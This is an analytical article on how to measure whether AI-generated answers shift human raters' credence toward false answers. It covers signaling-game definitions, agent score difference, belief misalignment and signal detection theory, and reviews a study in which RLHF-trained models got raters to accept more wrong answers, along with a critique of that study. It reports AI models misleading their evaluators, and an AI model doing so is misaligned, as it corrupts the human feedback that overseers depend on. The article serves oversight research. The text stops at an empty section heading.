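# Eliciting human raters' credences about the correctness of AI-generated answers

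## A rater's credence and its shift toward a false answer

Developers of AI systems often pay people, called raters, to judge the systems' answers. A rater's credence is the probability they actually assign to a claim, usually the claim that a particular answer is correct. Some researchers define a misleading answer as one that moves the rater's credence toward something false. Researchers can't observe credences directly, so they have to infer them from reports, meaning whatever the rater clicks, writes down or bets.

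Suppose an AI system gets an arithmetic word problem wrong. The rater first sees only the answer, cannot tell whether it is right, and has a credence of 0.5 that it is correct. The rater then reads the system's fluent explanation, misses an error in the third line, and raises the credence to 0.8. The rater's prior credence is 0.5 and the posterior credence is 0.8. The two possible states are "the answer is correct" and "the answer is incorrect". The first is false here, so the increase in credence is a shift toward the false state.

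Statisticians often convert probabilities to log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), because a change of a few percentage points matters much more near certainty than near 0.5. Log odds range from minus infinity to plus infinity. A credence of 0.5 has log odds of 0, 0.8 has log odds of 1.39, and 0.2 has log odds of −1.39.

The 0.8 does not by itself show that the rater did anything wrong. A rater who gives 0.8 to a hundred answers, eighty of which are correct, is perfectly calibrated, meaning that the probabilities match the observed frequencies. Yet on the other twenty answers the rater holds a credence of 0.8 in something false, and if those credences started at 0.5, all twenty shifted toward the false state. Anyone who learns from imperfect evidence will sometimes shift the wrong way. Discrimination is a separate property that describes how well ratings separate correct answers from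 incorrect ones, whatever their overall level. A rater who gives 0.9 to every correct answer and 0.7 to every incorrect one discriminates perfectly but is poorly calibrated. A rater who gives 0.5 to every answer in a set where half are correct is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.

Developers also use these judgments to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters judge a model's outputs, the developer usually fits a second model to predict those judgments, and training pushes the first model toward outputs that the second scores highly. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) points out that RLHF depends on humans' ability to judge the correctness or value of AI outputs. If an explanation raises raters' credence in a wrong answer from 0.5 to 0.8, training will therefore tend to reward that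 answer.

### When a signal misleads

Defining misleadingness by changes in probability comes from the study of signaling games, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969 and Brian Skyrms later recast in evolutionary terms. In these games, a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act, and the state and the act together determine each player's payoff. In the running example, the AI system is the sender, its explanation is the signal, and the rater is the receiver. The fit is imperfect because a system that makes an arithmetic slip may be unable to detect that its answer is wrong. This matters little, because the definition of misleading information does not depend on what the sender knows.

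Skyrms gave the definition in his 2010 book *Signals*, and Fallis and Lewis quote and then criticize it in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*. A signal carries information about a state if receiving it changes that state's probability. The information is misleading if the signal lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of some other state. Skyrms keeps the word "deception" for misleading signals that are sent systematically and that benefit the sender and harm the receiver.

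Skyrms also has a way of recording everything a signal does to the probabilities at once. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, writes out the formula. For a signal M and states S₁ to Sₙ, the informational content of M is the vector

⟨log₂ P(S₁|M) − log₂ P(S₁), …, log₂ P(Sₙ|M) − log₂ P(Sₙ)⟩

Each entry is the base-2 logarithm, in bits, of one state's posterior probability divided by its prior. It is positive if the signal raised that probability and negative if the signal lowered it. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) gives the example of four equally likely states and a signal that rules out all but the second. The signal's content is ⟨−∞, 2, −∞, −∞⟩, where 2 is the base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by 1/4. In these terms, a signal is misleading if the entry for the actual state is negative or the entry for any other state is positive.

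Fallis and Lewis object to the second half of that condition. A street performer hides a ball under one of three cups and lets a passer-by turn over the third cup, which is empty. The passer-by's probabilities go from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). If the ball is under the second cup, the probability of a false state, that the ball is under the first cup, has gone up, so seeing the empty cup counts as misleading by Skyrms's definition. But the passer-by has only learned one place where the ball is not, and the probability of the true state has risen just as much.

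They also find stranger results. If the first of three states is the actual one, a move from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) misleads because the second state gains probability. The move straight back also misleads, because the third state gains probability. A move onward from (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) misleads for the same reason, although the two forward moves together raise the probability of the true state and lower that of both false ones.

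Fallis and Lewis propose instead that a signal misleads if and only if it makes the probabilities less accurate. This definition needs a measure of inaccuracy, and philosophers defend more than one. The logarithmic rule takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the actual state and ignores how the remaining probability is spread over the other states. The Brier rule adds up the squared gaps between each probability and its ideal value, which is 1 for the actual state and 0 for the others. In the shell game, logarithmic inaccuracy falls from 1.10 to 0.69 and Brier inaccuracy from 0.67 to 0.50, so the passer-by's probabilities become more accurate by either rule. Fallis and Lewis stay neutral between the rules because every measure in the literature classifies their cases the same way.

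The logarithmic and Brier rules can disagree in other cases. If the first of three answers is correct and a rater's probabilities go from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (0.35, 0.65, 0), the logarithmic score improves slightly, but Brier inaccuracy rises from 0.67 to 0.85 because 0.65 of the probability is now on a single false answer. So whether an AI's explanation misled the rater on a multiple-choice question can depend on the scoring rule.

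These troubles disappear when there are only two states, "correct" and "incorrect". The two probabilities sum to one, so raising the probability of the false state lowers that of the true state by the same amount, and there is no third state for a signal to eliminate. Skyrms's two conditions are therefore equivalent, and every reasonable measure of inaccuracy agrees with them. Fallis and Lewis give a two-state game in which a signal lowers the probability of the true state from 1/2 to 1/3, and they call this clearly sufficient for misleading the receiver. A rater whose credence that a wrong answer is correct rises from 0.5 to 0.8 has been misled under both Skyrms's definition and the one based on inaccuracy.

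Whether a rater has moved toward the truth can depend on how the states are defined. Suppose a question has three options, the AI system picks A, the right answer is B, and the rater begins with a credence of 1/3 in each. The system's explanation correctly rules out C and leaves the rater torn between A and B. Over the three options, the rater has moved to (1/2, 1/2, 0), which is closer to the truth, as in the shell game example. Over the two states "the AI's answer is correct" and "the AI's answer is incorrect", the same rater has been misled, because their credence in the false state has risen from 1/3 to 1/2. A study that asks only "is this answer correct?" will therefore record a shift toward the false state, even though the rater has learned something about the question.

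The accuracy definition also has a drawback, which Fallis and Lewis accept. Female *Photuris* fireflies imitate the mating flash of *Photinus* females, then eat the *Photinus* males that approach. Once the males' responses have adjusted to the actual mix of senders, the flash rules out the possibility that no female of either kind is near, but leaves the relative probability of the two kinds unchanged. The accuracy definition therefore doesn't count the flash as misleading, even when a *Photuris* female sends it and eats the male that responds.

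Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, deal with such cases by separating the information in a signal from its literal content. A signal gets its content from the contexts in which sender and receiver share an interest, so the flash still means "receptive *Photinus*" when a predator sends it, but is then false. In their human example, a used-car seller's opening claim may be literally false, while the only information in it is that sellers open with such claims. Similarly, an AI system's statement "I am certain of this answer" could be false without shifting any rater's credence, if raters have learned that the system always says this. Counting false statements will therefore sometimes give the opposite result from measuring shifts in credence.

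A shift toward the false state is also not enough for deception. Theorists add the condition that the sender benefits, and the forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* explains that this distinguishes communication that systematically misleads receivers from a signal that happens to mislead once. The condition excludes, for example, the perfectly calibrated rater's twenty false shifts. Fallis and Lewis argue that Skyrms states it too loosely. In their two-state game, the sender gets 4 from the misleading signal and would get 0 if the receiver knew the truth, which satisfies Skyrms's condition. But the sender's average payoff in that state is 4.5, so the misleading signal becomes rarer over time under the usual evolutionary dynamics. RLHF has roughly this structure, with reward in place of payoff. By the same reasoning, a shift in raters' credence is worrying to the extent that it earns an answer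 more reward than the alternatives would.

### Objective probabilities and a rater's credence

The probabilities in Skyrms's theory need not be anyone's beliefs. Skyrms wanted an account that covers bacteria, so he describes a signal as changing the "probabilities of states", without mentioning minds. Fallis and Lewis follow him, and note that these are probabilities from the receiver's standpoint even where they are not the receiver's credences. Shea and colleagues say more explicitly that states have objective probabilities, and that a signal's informational content depends only on those probabilities and the sender's rule, meaning how often the sender uses each signal in each state.

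In a hypothetical case, half of an AI system's answers are correct, and the system writes a polished explanation for 80% of its correct answers and 20% of its incorrect ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an answer is correct, given a polished explanation, is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 0.8. The polished explanation raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8 even if no rater reads it. *Signals that make a difference* makes a related criticism of Skyrms, arguing that his formal measure captures the information that signals carry but does not capture any flow of information through a network.

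If the developer retrains the system to write a polished explanation for every answer, right or wrong, the objective probability that an answer is correct given polish drops to 0.5, the same as the unconditional probability. Polish then carries no information about correctness, so it isn't misleading by Skyrms's definition. But a rater who still takes it as a sign of correctness raises their credence from 0.5 to 0.8. Conversely, when polish does raise the objective probability to 0.8, a rater who ignores explanations stays at 0.5.

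Fallis and Lewis close the gap by assuming that the receiver always makes the best response to the sender's strategy, as if he knew it. They justify this by evolution or long learning. Raters of AI systems often have no chance to learn this way, because developers replace the models and many raters never find out which of their verdicts were right. Their situation is closer to the one Fallis and Lewis describe for the first *Photinus* males to meet the imitation, when the mimicry was new and the flash did make the probabilities less accurate. Putting human raters' credences into the definition therefore changes what it measures.

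There are good reasons to use credence. When people talk about misleading a person, they usually mean affecting that person's credence. Fallis and Lewis's own example is a big bet in poker, which doesn't have to convince an opponent that the bettor has a strong hand, as long as it creates enough doubt to make him fold. In RLHF, too, the reward depends on what raters think and then report, and the objective probability affects the reward only through them.

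Measuring effects on the listener is also more practical. To compute the objective probability, a researcher must know how often the system sends this signal in each state, but a long free-text explanation is nearly unique. The researcher would first have to sort explanations into types, such as "polished", and the result would depend on the sorting. Measuring effects also lets a researcher avoid the question of what the AI system intends. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) takes this approach. Its working definition of deception is a misrepresentation of the truth that can bring about some behavior in the recipient, typically to the deceiver's benefit. It leaves out intent because the field has not settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models.

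Measuring a rater's credence makes the result depend on the rater. The same explanation may raise a hurried novice's credence in a false answer from 0.5 to 0.8 and leave a mathematician's at 0.01. A measure built on the novice's credence reflects both the explanation and the novice, so the AI system may get the blame for a careless reader or the credit for a stubborn one. Credences cannot be observed directly, and people probably do not always have precise ones. Raters also hold mistaken beliefs about how reliable AI answers are, which distort both their prior and posterior credences.

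These objections are serious, but they do not seem to justify going back to objective probabilities alone. By that standard, the system that polishes everything would not be faulted, even though it is the one we would want to catch. The objections do mean that researchers must report who their raters were. The objective probability is still a useful benchmark where someone can compute it. Suppose a rater's posterior is 0.8. If the objective probability is also 0.8, the rater read the evidence well and was unlucky, but if it is 0.5, the rater misread the signal.

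### The example in points, log odds and bits

The size of the shift in the running example depends on the unit.

| Quantity | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credence in "correct" (the false state) | 0.5 | 0.8 | +30 points |
| Log odds of "correct" | 0 | 1.39 | +1.39 |
| log₂ of credence in "correct" | −1 | −0.32 | +0.68 bits |
| log₂ of credence in "incorrect" (the actual state) | −1 | −2.32 | −1.32 bits |
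| Brier inaccuracy | 0.50 | 1.28 | +0.78 |

The two rows in bits are Skyrms's content vector, ⟨0.68, −1.32⟩, with the rater's credences in place of objective probabilities. The decrease for the true answer is about twice the increase for the false one, because the rater's credence in the true answer falls by a factor of 2.5, from 0.5 to 0.2, while credence in the false answer rises by a factor of only 1.6, from 0.5 to 0.8. The two entries differ by exactly 2 bits, which is the shift in log odds of 1.39 when converted to natural logarithms (2 × ln 2).

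Which of two raters shifted more can depend on the unit. A second rater starts with a credence of 0.9 in the wrong answer and rises to 0.97 after reading the explanation. This is a shift of 7 percentage points, compared with 30 for the first rater. In log odds the two shifts are nearly the same, at 1.28 for the second rater and 1.39 for the first. The second rater's shift is larger when measured by the fall in the log probability of the true state, which is 1.74 bits compared with 1.32.

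In theory, log odds are the best measure of how strongly a rater took the explanation as evidence. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the explanation is if the answer is correct than if it is not. A Bayesian rater who goes from 0.5 to 0.8 has treated this ratio as four, which adds ln 4, or 1.39, to the log odds from any starting credence. But log odds are very sensitive to small differences near 0% and 100%. A rater who reports 100% has infinite log odds, and the difference between 99% and 99.9%, which few people could mean precisely, is 2.31 in log odds, larger than the shift from 0.5 to 0.8. Probability points are therefore safer when raters' reports are rough.

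### Agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues designed their measure for the study of scalable oversight, the problem of giving useful human feedback to AI systems that may be more capable than the humans. A judge, who can be a person or a weaker model, considers a question with two possible answers. In one run an AI agent argues for the true answer, and p_true is the probability the judge then gives that answer. In a separate run the agent argues for the false answer, and p_false is the probability the judge gives the false one. The agent score difference is

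ASD = log p_true − log p_false

If the judge believes the truthful agent with probability 0.8 and the lying agent with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of these probabilities is 0.29. The two probabilities come from different runs, so they need not sum to one. A positive difference means that an agent trying to persuade the judge does better by arguing for the truth.

A judge can be accurate without exercising any oversight. One who believes whatever the AI says will be right most of the time if the AI usually tells the truth. In an informal check by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer on over 90% of a sample of grade-school math problems. The agent score difference is meant to detect this lack of oversight. A judge who always believes the AI gives its answer probability 1 whether the answer is true or false, so the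 difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities is 0.

The ASD does not measure shift, however. Suppose the judge in the running example gives 0.8 to the wrong answer after hearing the case for it, and would have given 0.95 to the right answer after hearing the case for that. The ASD is 0.17, which is positive, so the procedure favors the truth even though the judge moved 30 points toward a false answer. A judge who started at 0.8 on the wrong answer and did not move could produce the same ASD.

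In the NaiveJudge baseline, the judge gives probabilities without hearing from any agent, so the ASD is just the judge's prior log odds in favor of the true answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues compared this baseline with three other setups, using a small model, GPT-4o-mini, as the judge on 100 grade-school math problems, each with a plausible wrong answer that a model had generated. In "propaganda", their simple model of RLHF, the judge reads a single argument for one side. In "consultancy", the judge can also question the agent, and in "debate", two agents argue against each other.

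For these results, they used a Brier version of the score to avoid infinities. Their formula simplifies to 2 × (p_true − p_false), so halving a reported score gives the difference in probability.

| Setup | Reported score | Difference in probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NaiveJudge | 1.235 | 0.62 |
| Propaganda | 1.229 | 0.61 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.283 to 0.367 | 0.14 to 0.18 |
| Debate (four versions) | 1.366 to 1.423 | 0.68 to 0.71 |

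The near tie between the first two rows means that the gap between p_true and p_false was about the same with one-sided arguments as without them. On average, then, an argument for the wrong answer raised the judge's probability of that answer about as much as an argument for the right answer raised the probability of the right one. The ASD does not show whether both rises were large or both were zero. The arguments do seem to have moved the judge, because its expected accuracy score (closer to zero is better) fell from −0.238 with no arguments to −0.341 with one-sided ones. These results come from one weak judge model and a set of easy problems, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe the experiment as small and demonstrative. It did not test whether human raters would be as easy to push in both directions.

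### Belief misalignment

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, put the prior into the formula itself. They describe the world by a list of facts, each with the value 1 if true and 0 if false, and the listener's beliefs by a matching list of numbers. The distance between beliefs and truth is the sum of the absolute differences. If the speaker makes n utterances in the dialogue, then

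belief misalignment = (final distance − initial distance) / n

The running example has one fact, "the answer is correct", with the value 0. The listener's distance from that value rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in one utterance, so the belief misalignment is 0.3. For a single yes-or-no fact, the measure is the shift in probability points per utterance, positive when the listener moves away from the truth. The example also fits the formal model of the listener, which treats each of the speaker's statements as true with probability 1 − ε. With ε equal to 0.2, a listener who starts at 0.5 ends at 0.8.

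An earlier measure, deceptive regret, adds up how much the beliefs change, regardless of direction. Abdulhai and colleagues show the difference with a house seller who answers every question honestly. The buyer starts with two wrong beliefs out of five and ends with none. Belief misalignment is −0.67, a clear improvement, but deceptive regret is 2 on a scale that runs from about 0 to 2.5 for this task, which makes the honest seller look highly deceptive.

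Twenty annotators rated 60 dialogues from 1 (least deceptive) to 5 (most deceptive), and their ratings were used to test which measure best matches human opinion. The dialogues came from four tasks: selling a house, giving nutrition advice, asking for charity donations, and bargaining over items. The measures correlated with the human ratings as follows:

| Measure | Correlation with annotators |
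| --- | --- |
| Belief misalignment | 0.788 |
| Deceptive regret | 0.738 |
| Share of utterances a model judged deceptive | 0.672 |
| Share of utterances a model judged false | 0.609 |
| Deceptiveness on a 1–5 scale, as a model rated it | 0.584 |

Both measures that track the listener's beliefs did better than the three that examine the speaker's words, which gives some support to this literature's general approach. Belief misalignment's lead over deceptive regret is less certain. If we treat the 60 dialogues as independent observations, the 95% interval around belief misalignment's 0.788 runs from roughly 0.67 to 0.87, which easily includes deceptive regret's 0.738. The annotators judged how deceptive each dialogue was and did not report their own beliefs about the house or the charity, so the comparison does not test whether belief misalignment measures a listener's beliefs accurately.

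It may not do so reliably, because no listener ever stated a belief. Both the speaker and the listener were language models, and a model then estimated the listener's beliefs from the transcript. That model was prompted to give a single integer, and every belief in the worked examples is 0 or 1. With that coding, the shift in the running example would be 1 or 0, depending on which way the model rounded 0.5.

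A positive score in the published averages also doesn't necessarily mean that listeners moved toward a false answer, because Abdulhai and colleagues rescale the scores to lie between 0 and 1. They interpret an average of 0.41 across tasks as a non-trivial level of deception. Raw scores in the house task generally run from −1 to 0.5. If the rescaling is linear over that range, a listener whose credence did not change gets about 0.67, so the house task's average of 0.42 implies that listeners, on average, ended closer to the truth than they began. If it instead covers the formula's full theoretical range, which is symmetric around zero, a listener whose credence did not change gets 0.5, which is still above the house task's average.

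Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that belief misalignment depends on the listener. It may overstate deception when a listener misreads the speaker or reacts too strongly to minor cues, and may understate it when the listener is skeptical. They respond that they simulate a rational listener, but researchers who use human raters cannot rely on that defense.

### Why a shift needs two reports

A posterior credence of 0.8 in a wrong answer doesn't show how the explanation changed the rater's credence, because it is compatible with any prior. If the rater began at 0.5, the explanation raised the credence by 30 points, toward the false answer. If the rater began at 0.8, it changed nothing, and if the rater began at 0.95, it lowered the credence by 15 points, toward the truth. The same problem appears in the formal theory. Shea and colleagues prefer to represent a signal's content by the vector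 of posterior probabilities alone, without Skyrms's ratios, but they acknowledge that this vector is well defined even when the signal has changed nothing. They therefore have to stipulate that such a signal has no content.

A worked example from Abdulhai and colleagues shows how easily the prior is overlooked. A charity worker talks to a possible donor at length about a planned kitchen in Kenya and avoids the charity's weak points. Abdulhai and colleagues attribute the belief misalignment of 0.25 to what the worker left out, and they say the donor is led to believe, falsely, that the charity has already helped 100 children. But they also list that belief, and a false belief about the charity's staff, among those the donor held before the conversation started, so neither can account for any of the 0.25.

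The rise comes from two other facts. According to the estimating model's last reading, the donor has started to believe that the charity has high overheads, which is false in this example, and no longer believes that the kitchen exists, although it does and the worker had described it in nearly every turn. That looks more like an error in the last estimate than a change of mind. Someone who compared only the donor's final beliefs with the truth would have counted four errors and could have blamed the worker for all of them.

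To measure a rater's prior, a researcher has to decide what to show the rater first. A rater cannot have a credence that "this answer is correct" before knowing the answer. In the running example, the rater saw the answer alone and then the explanation, so the shift measures the effect of the explanation. If the researcher instead asks, before showing anything, how likely the system is to be right on questions of this kind, the shift also includes the effect of the answer itself. A silly answer would then lower the credence before the rater read any argument for it.

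The same rater can report a credence before and after seeing the explanation, but a rater who first reported 50% may then adjust too little, or may guess what the study is about and adjust too much. To keep the first report from influencing the second, one group of raters can report after seeing only the answer and another after seeing both the answer and the explanation. With random assignment and enough raters, this gives a fair estimate of the average shift, but it cannot show which raters moved toward the false state and which moved away.

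## Accept-or-reject verdicts

The simplest report a researcher can collect is a verdict, in which the rater marks an answer as correct or incorrect. A verdict takes one click, so a fixed budget buys many of them, and raters need no skill with numbers to give one. It also matches a decision people face, since anyone who gets an answer from an AI system must either rely on it or not. But a verdict gives very little information about the rater's credence.

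### The acceptance threshold

A rater can go wrong by accepting an incorrect answer or by rejecting a correct one. Suppose each mistake has a cost and right verdicts cost nothing. A rater with credence p that the answer is correct expects to lose (1 − p) × (cost of a false acceptance) by accepting, and p × (cost of a false rejection) by rejecting. Accepting is at least as good whenever p ≥ t, where

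t = cost of a false acceptance / (cost of a false acceptance + cost of a false rejection)

This t is the rater's acceptance threshold. If a false acceptance and a false rejection are equally bad, t is 0.5. If a false acceptance is three times as bad as a false rejection, t is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. For a rater with a credence of exactly 0.75, the expected loss is then 0.75 either way: 0.25 × 3 for accepting and 0.75 × 1 for rejecting.

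In the running example, the explanation raises the rater's credence in a wrong answer from 0.5 to 0.8. With a threshold of 0.75, the rater rejects the answer before reading the explanation and accepts it afterwards. A second rater, who thinks false acceptances are nine times as bad as false rejections, has a threshold of 0.9 and rejects the answer both times, although the explanation raised both raters' credences by the same amount.

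A verdict records only which side of the threshold the credence is on. If the threshold t is 0.5, a rater whose credence rises 15 points, from 0.30 to 0.45, rejects the answer both times, so the verdicts don't show the change. Another rater's credence rises only 4 points, from 0.48 to 0.52, and the verdict changes from reject to accept. Even when a researcher knows that t is 0.5, a changed verdict could result from a shift of anywhere from almost nothing to almost 100 points.

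Averaging over many raters helps, because more of them will cross the threshold when the typical shift in credence is large. But the acceptance rate depends on thresholds as well as credences. Suppose raters' credences in a set of wrong answers are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, and everyone's threshold is 0.6. A third of the verdicts are then acceptances. If the answers mislead raters more, raising every credence by 0.1, the acceptance rate rises to half. It also rises to half if the credences stay the same but the raters become less strict, lowering their threshold to 0.5.

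### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, addresses part of this problem. It assumes that each answer gives the rater an impression whose strength varies from answer to answer. In the simplest version, the strengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of d′/2 for correct answers and −d′/2 for incorrect ones. The rater accepts an answer whenever the strength is at least c. The distance d′ between the averages is the rater's sensitivity, a measure of discrimination. The cutoff c is called the criterion, and it is negative when the rater leans toward accepting and positive when the rater leans toward rejecting.

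Let H be the share of correct answers the rater accepts and F the share of incorrect answers the rater accepts, which is the false positive rate. If z converts a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A researcher needs both the acceptance rate for correct answers (H) and the acceptance rate for incorrect answers (F) to estimate a rater's sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c). Consider a rater who accepts 69% of correct answers and 31% of incorrect ones, which gives d′ = 1 and c = 0. With a new AI system, the rater accepts 50% of incorrect answers. If the rater has become more lenient but is equally sensitive, H will have risen to 84%. If the rater can no longer distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones and the criterion has not changed, H will have fallen to 50%. Verdicts on incorrect answers alone could not distinguish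 these two cases.

With few verdicts per rater, H or F is often exactly 0 or 1, where z is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people check AI-assisted work, gives the usual correction of adding one half to the count and one to the total. A rater who accepts all 10 of 10 correct answers then gets a rate of 10.5/11, or about 95%.

The criterion is not the same thing as the acceptance threshold. For a Bayesian rater who believes that a share π of the answers are correct, an impression of strength x leads to log odds of

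ln(π/(1−π)) + d′x

The rater accepts when this reaches the log odds of t, so

c = [ln(t/(1−t)) − ln(π/(1−π))] / d′

With d′ = 1 and π = 0.5, a threshold of 0.5 gives a criterion c of 0. A threshold of 0.75 gives a c of 1.10, at which the rater accepts only 27% of correct answers and 5% of incorrect ones. But if the rater with the 0.75 threshold believes that three quarters of the system's answers are correct, c returns to 0, and their verdicts match those of a rater with a threshold of 0.5 who believes that half are correct. So with verdicts on both correct and incorrect answers, signal detection theory can separate sensitivity from a general readiness to accept, but it can't determine whether that readiness comes from higher credences or a lower threshold.

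A lenient criterion is not necessarily a mistake. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* derives the best criterion from how harmful each kind of error is and how common errors are, and describes over-reliance as using a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes.

### Verdicts before and after RLHF

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of verdicts on misleading AI answers. The researchers tested whether RLHF makes a model better at convincing people without making it better at the task, by having people judge answers it gave before and after RLHF.

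In the question-answering task, the model read a question about a long passage (about 5,000 tokens on average), chose one of two answers and argued for it. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. Both models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even then. For question answering, Wen and colleagues tried a task-specific reward that imitated human judgments of answers with arguments, and a general reward that came from ChatbotArena, a website where users choose between two models' replies. For programming, the model was rewarded if its program passed the problem's two simplest tests, which approximated how raters checked programs in a pilot study.

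Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged the answers to questions, and 10 students with Python experience judged the programs. Wen and colleagues had hired 45 people for question answering and 20 for programming, then dropped those who did badly in training, including some who agreed blindly with the model. Raters had 3 minutes per question and could see the passage. They had 10 minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. They didn't know which version of the model had produced an answer, and nobody saw the same question twice.

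Each rater chose one of five levels of confidence that the output was correct: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Wen and colleagues counted anything above 50% as acceptance, so 50% ("unsure") counted as rejection. If raters picked the level nearest to their credence, they accepted an output only when their credence was above about 62.5%.

They sampled 250 questions per task, and the results were as follows.

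| Training reward | Approval | Evaluation error rate | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question answering, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Question answering, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Approval is the share of all outputs that raters accepted, and the error rate is the share of all verdicts that were wrong. Approval rose although the models barely improved. Under the general reward, the share of correct answers fell by 1.8 percentage points. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setup, made more errors on the trained model, so the change was not due to a few gullible people. Raters were also no less careful with the trained model. They used the full three minutes for both models' answers, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's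 programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540).

The false positive rate covers only questions that both models got wrong, about 100 per task given how Wen and colleagues drew their sample. This restriction makes the comparison cleaner, especially in question answering, where each question had two options. Both models must have picked the same wrong option, so only their arguments differed. In programming, two wrong programs can be wrong in different ways and to different degrees. The rate also does not cover questions that only one of the models got wrong.

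The confidence levels add detail to the verdicts. After RLHF, raters more often said "correct" with 100% confidence on wrong answers to the reading questions. On wrong programs, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues suggest that raters knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs. They also warn against treating the confidence levels as true probabilities, because the study's payments discouraged raters from choosing 50%.

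The study shows that more raters passed the credence threshold for accepting an answer with the trained model's outputs than with the original model's. Because no rater reported a prior credence, it doesn't show how far either model's outputs shifted anyone's credence.

### Whether leniency could explain the results

Raters who became more lenient toward everything would also have accepted more wrong answers. The acceptance threshold itself is unlikely to have changed, because questions were randomly assigned and raters judged both models' outputs without knowing which model had produced them, so a mistake had the same consequences for both. But the trained model might have raised raters' credences in its right and wrong answers alike, which would look like a lower threshold. In that case, raters should also have accepted correct answers more often.

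The published totals are enough to check this roughly. Let K be the share of outputs that are correct, A the approval rate and E the error rate. Approvals consist of accepted correct outputs and accepted incorrect ones, and errors of rejected correct outputs and accepted incorrect ones:

A = KH + (1 − K)F

E = K(1 − H) + (1 − K)F

Subtracting the second from the first cancels the false positive rate and gives A − E = K(2H − 1). Wen and colleagues weighted all three totals to represent the same population of questions, so the formula applies to them.

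Under the general reward, A rose by 9.4 points and E by 7.4, while K fell from about 52% to about 50%. This implies that acceptance of correct answers rose by only about 2 to 4 points, whatever the starting approval rate. Adding the two equations instead of subtracting them shows that acceptance of incorrect answers rose by 15 to 19 points across all questions, somewhat less than the rise on questions both models got wrong.

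These numbers suggest that raters became both more lenient and worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. If the original model's false positive rate of 46.7% held for all its wrong answers, raters accepted about 65% of its correct ones. If raters had only become more lenient, a rise in the false positive rate to 64% would have raised acceptance of correct answers to about 79%, but the totals imply 67%. In signal detection terms, the criterion moved from about −0.15 to −0.40, which is more lenient, and sensitivity fell from about 0.46 to 0.09, which is close to guessing.

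Leniency explains the other two setups even less well. If correctness stayed about the same, acceptance of correct answers fell by roughly 10 points under the task-specific reward and did not change in programming. These estimates are rough because each setup had only about 125 correct outputs per model, so sampling error could move any one of them by about 12 points in either direction. The general-reward result alone would therefore not settle whether leniency is the explanation. But acceptance of correct answers did not rise nearly as much as acceptance of incorrect ones in any of the three setups.

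The examples Wen and colleagues give suggest that training removed the flaws by which raters recognized wrong answers. The original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote, while the trained model's wrong programs could pass all of them. One passed every test its rater tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The original model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves, and the trained model's were more consistent. Correct answers presumably had fewer such flaws to begin with, so training gave raters less reason to accept them more often.

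### The critique of the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and argued that bugs produced much of the effect. In the reading task, the training code truncated the passages so much that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of examples no longer contained the information needed to answer. The reward model never received the passages. Training could therefore make the model's answers more convincing but hardly more accurate. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. In the programming task, the code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

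Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training under the general reward with a newer model, Llama 3.1, and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with a change from about 52% to about 50% in the original. When they kept the new model but truncated the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, but a rising reward no longer came with falling accuracy, as it had in the original. The original authors told them that the limited information was a deliberate part of a realistic setup, but Chandna and colleagues point out that this appears nowhere in the paper.

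This is a serious objection to the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, but it matters much less for the study's measurement of raters. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part, and the raters did accept far more wrong answers from the trained model, whatever made it misleading. The critique also helps explain the low sensitivity. When the relevant part of the passage is missing from its input, the model has to guess, and it argues for right and wrong guesses in the same way.

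In a smaller experiment with broadly similar results, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead of a stand-in for human judgment, and had raters judge 160 of the questions. Correctness went up, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had under the flawed rewards. In question answering, the models' arguments were often unconvincing and raters tended to choose "unsure".

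### Signal detection in recent studies

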